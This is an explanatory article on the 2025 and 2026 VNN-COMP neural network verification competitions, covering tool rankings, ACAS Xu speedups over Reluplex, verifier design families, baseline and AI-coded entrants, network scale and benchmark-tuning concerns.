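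In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report scores of 1,566.9 for alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1,228.4 for PyRAT. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored about 98% of the maximum in both years. NeuralSAT fell from 89% to 72%, even though both competition reports list the same version of its code. If the code was indeed the same, the score fell because of new benchmarks and the way NeuralSAT's answers were handled.

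The 2025 organisers calculated a second ranking that accepted counterexamples even if they missed the condition by up to one millionth. The first four places stayed the same, but SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 because accepting more counterexamples from other tools turned more of its "holds" answers into errors.

Scores from different years can't be compared to measure progress, because the benchmarks change and each score depends on the best rival's result. In both years, the organisers suggested keeping some benchmarks fixed so that progress could be measured.

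### ACAS Xu, nine years on

The ACAS Xu benchmark allows a rough comparison over time, because its networks and properties still come from the Reluplex paper. The property holds in 139 of its 186 instances and is violated in the other 47. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per instance. alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186, CORA solved 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each.

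The last six instances in the published list appear to be properties 5 to 10, each on a single network. Times are in seconds:

| Property | Result in 2026 | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 19,355 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | holds | 180,288 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 7 | violated | timeout | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | violated | 40,102 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | holds | 99,634 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
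| 10 | holds | 19,944 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

On property 1, Reluplex spent more than four and a half days proving 41 networks safe and did not resolve the other four. PyRAT proved the property for all 45 in just over a minute of total running time.

These times exclude startup, which takes about 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck and 7.5 for PyRAT. The 2026 machines were also much more powerful, and both tools could use a GPU, but hardware can't explain most of the difference. With 64 virtual processors and no GPU, nnenum proved property 5 in 7.1 seconds and property 6 in 36.4, about 2,700 and 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

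The 2026 entry list does not include Reluplex, its successor Marabou, AI2 or ReluVal, so the competition does not compare them directly with the current tools.

### Which designs do well?

The early choice between exact search and a single pass with an abstraction no longer separates the tools. Most entrants compute over-approximations and split the problem when these are too loose. They fall into these groups, with 2026 places in brackets:

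| Method | Tools |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds, with splitting | alpha-beta-CROWN (1), NeuralSAT (4), Bright (7) |
| Zonotopes, with splitting | PyRAT (3), CORA (6) |
| Star sets | NNV (5), n2v (8), nnenum (11) |
| A combination of all these | Vibecheck (2) |
| Other abstractions, with splitting | ACT (10), Agate (13) |
| Linear bounds, without splitting | SuperSimple (9) |
| Sampling and optimisation, without proofs | SobolBox (12) |

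PyRAT and CORA use AI2's approach of pushing zonotopes through the network, but they continue after the first pass. Agate is close to ReluVal's original idea, since it computes interval bounds and splits the inputs. No entrant describes its main method as a search like Reluplex's, which repairs disagreeing ReLU pairs. Exact solvers now have a smaller role; alpha-beta-CROWN, for example, uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks.

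Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and a GPU. Ten of the 13 teams chose a machine with a GPU, and the highest-placed tool without one came ninth. But a tool can place high without a GPU, as PyRAT did when it came third in 2025.

The ranking also favors tools that enter many benchmarks, because a tool scores nothing on those it doesn't attempt. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. On those 11 it scored 1,000.5, slightly more than PyRAT's 995.4, but it finished four places below PyRAT overall. Bright could be the better choice of the two for someone with an ordinary ReLU image classifier.

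### How far a simple tool gets

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline, which shows how much of the benchmark set needs sophisticated methods. It first runs projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the input in small steps towards a violation while keeping it inside the allowed region. If the attack fails, SuperSimple tries to prove the property without splitting, using bounds from CROWN and then from alpha-CROWN.

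This was enough to solve 1,551 instances, or 46% of the total. The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is informative because both tools use the same library for their bounds:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the violations are therefore easy to find, and more elaborate methods help mainly to prove that properties hold. Some of the gap may also come from hardware and tuning, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

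Kaulen also intended the tool to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. One candidate is a set of 150 malware classification problems, of which SuperSimple solved 149, one more than Vibecheck. SuperSimple also solved 92 of the 186 problems in ACAS Xu, so about half of that historic test set no longer requires splitting.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning developed largely by instructing an AI model. They say its GPU-based branch-and-bound method may be new.

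The same two developers worked on the 2026 version of nnenum, an older tool from their laboratory, which came eleventh. Vibecheck solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, partly because it supports a wide range of networks and uses a GPU.

Although Vibecheck was written quickly, it had no penalised answers in the regular track. This is good evidence that its counterexamples are correct, because the organisers check each one. It is weaker evidence that its 1,947 proofs are correct, because a false proof is penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Vibecheck also had the highest score on SoundnessBench.

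### What size of network can verifiers handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The changes allowed in its 18 instances range from a single pixel to the whole image. alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

Networks much smaller than VGG-16 can be harder to verify. Two vision transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many. They have two or three layers, and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Besides ReLUs, transformers contain several nonlinear operations that a verifier must also bound. The benchmark's proposers made verification feasible by shrinking the networks and replacing layer normalisation, a standard component. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties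 within the 100-second limit.

ACT reported proofs for all 200, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result. On a benchmark of ResNets, a common type of image classifier, ACT solved less than a third as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN. On SAT ReLU it proved only one of the 50 properties that hold. The transformer benchmark is also poor at exposing errors, because its proposers removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" could probably get full marks. The overall ranking of the 13 tools would be the same without this benchmark, so it doesn't depend on whether ACT's proofs are correct.

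The ResNets in the competition have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 177 of 200 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. On a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers with binary weights, no tool proved any property, though alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

Training affects difficulty as well. Before the competition, Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks with state-of-the-art certified training, and 4.99% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. For one network the figure was 14.33%. He built a benchmark from 60 of these properties, weighted towards the hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

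Language models appear in the competition only indirectly. In safeNLP, a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each property covers a box around the encodings of many rewordings of one sentence. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so the encoding of a new rewording could still fall outside the box.

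### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Teams can adapt their tools to the benchmarks. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final tools, so teams could plan on more than seven weeks to prepare. NNV's team chooses a different sequence of methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning.

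VNN-COMP has some protection against tuning to individual instances. On the competition's website, the organisers ask proposers for benchmarks that generate instances from a random seed, so the final images or input regions can differ from those that teams practised on. However, the networks are usually known in advance, and ACAS Xu uses the same 186 instances every time. Both competition reports list reducing tuning as a future goal.

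Entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, and members of other teams proposed at least six more. This could favour their own tools, but there is no clear sign of it in alpha-beta-CROWN's results. The tool had the best or joint best score on all 17 benchmarks from other proposers, but on only four of its team's seven. Without those seven, the top four tools would still finish in the same order, although CORA would overtake NNV for fifth place.

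The percentages depend on how the instances were chosen. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that CROWN alone could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Because these easy images are missing, alpha-beta-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 understates the share of ordinary test images it can settle.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes problems harder by rewriting existing networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing what the networks compute. Its 120 instances include the original versions. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, and PyRAT solved 94.

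### Tests with default settings

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested verifiers without adjusting their settings, as an ordinary user would. The study covered eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers, and used 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per property. König chose tools that had ranked in the top five in 2021 or 2022 or worked with a common software interface, so the results don't describe the 2026 versions.

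The three GPU-based tools gave these results on ReLU networks without max-pooling when each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The last two columns count instances that neither of the other two tools solved.

| Tool | MNIST, solved of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, solved of 2,500 | MNIST, solved alone | CIFAR-10, solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 | 0 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 | 18 | 20 |
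| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 | 8 | 250 |

BaDNB, a branch-and-bound tool that had come third in 2021, did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on MNIST. alpha-beta-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but at least one of the other two tools also solved each of them. König argues that a competition ranking hides this kind of difference, because a tool with a low total can still solve problems that the winner can't.

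Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one of these tools solved, 2,262 were violations and only 102 were proofs, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that BaDNB is better at proofs. Many of the failures were software errors rather than timeouts. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because it didn't support their structure or for unspecified technical reasons, and alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB returned mostly unexplained errors on some CIFAR-10 networks. These errors matter to users, but they are weak evidence about the underlying methods.

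The five tools without GPU support also had different strengths. On CIFAR-10, Neurify, the 2018 successor to ReluVal, solved 915 instances and VeriNet solved 841. When König gave each of these two tools half of the hour, together they solved 963.
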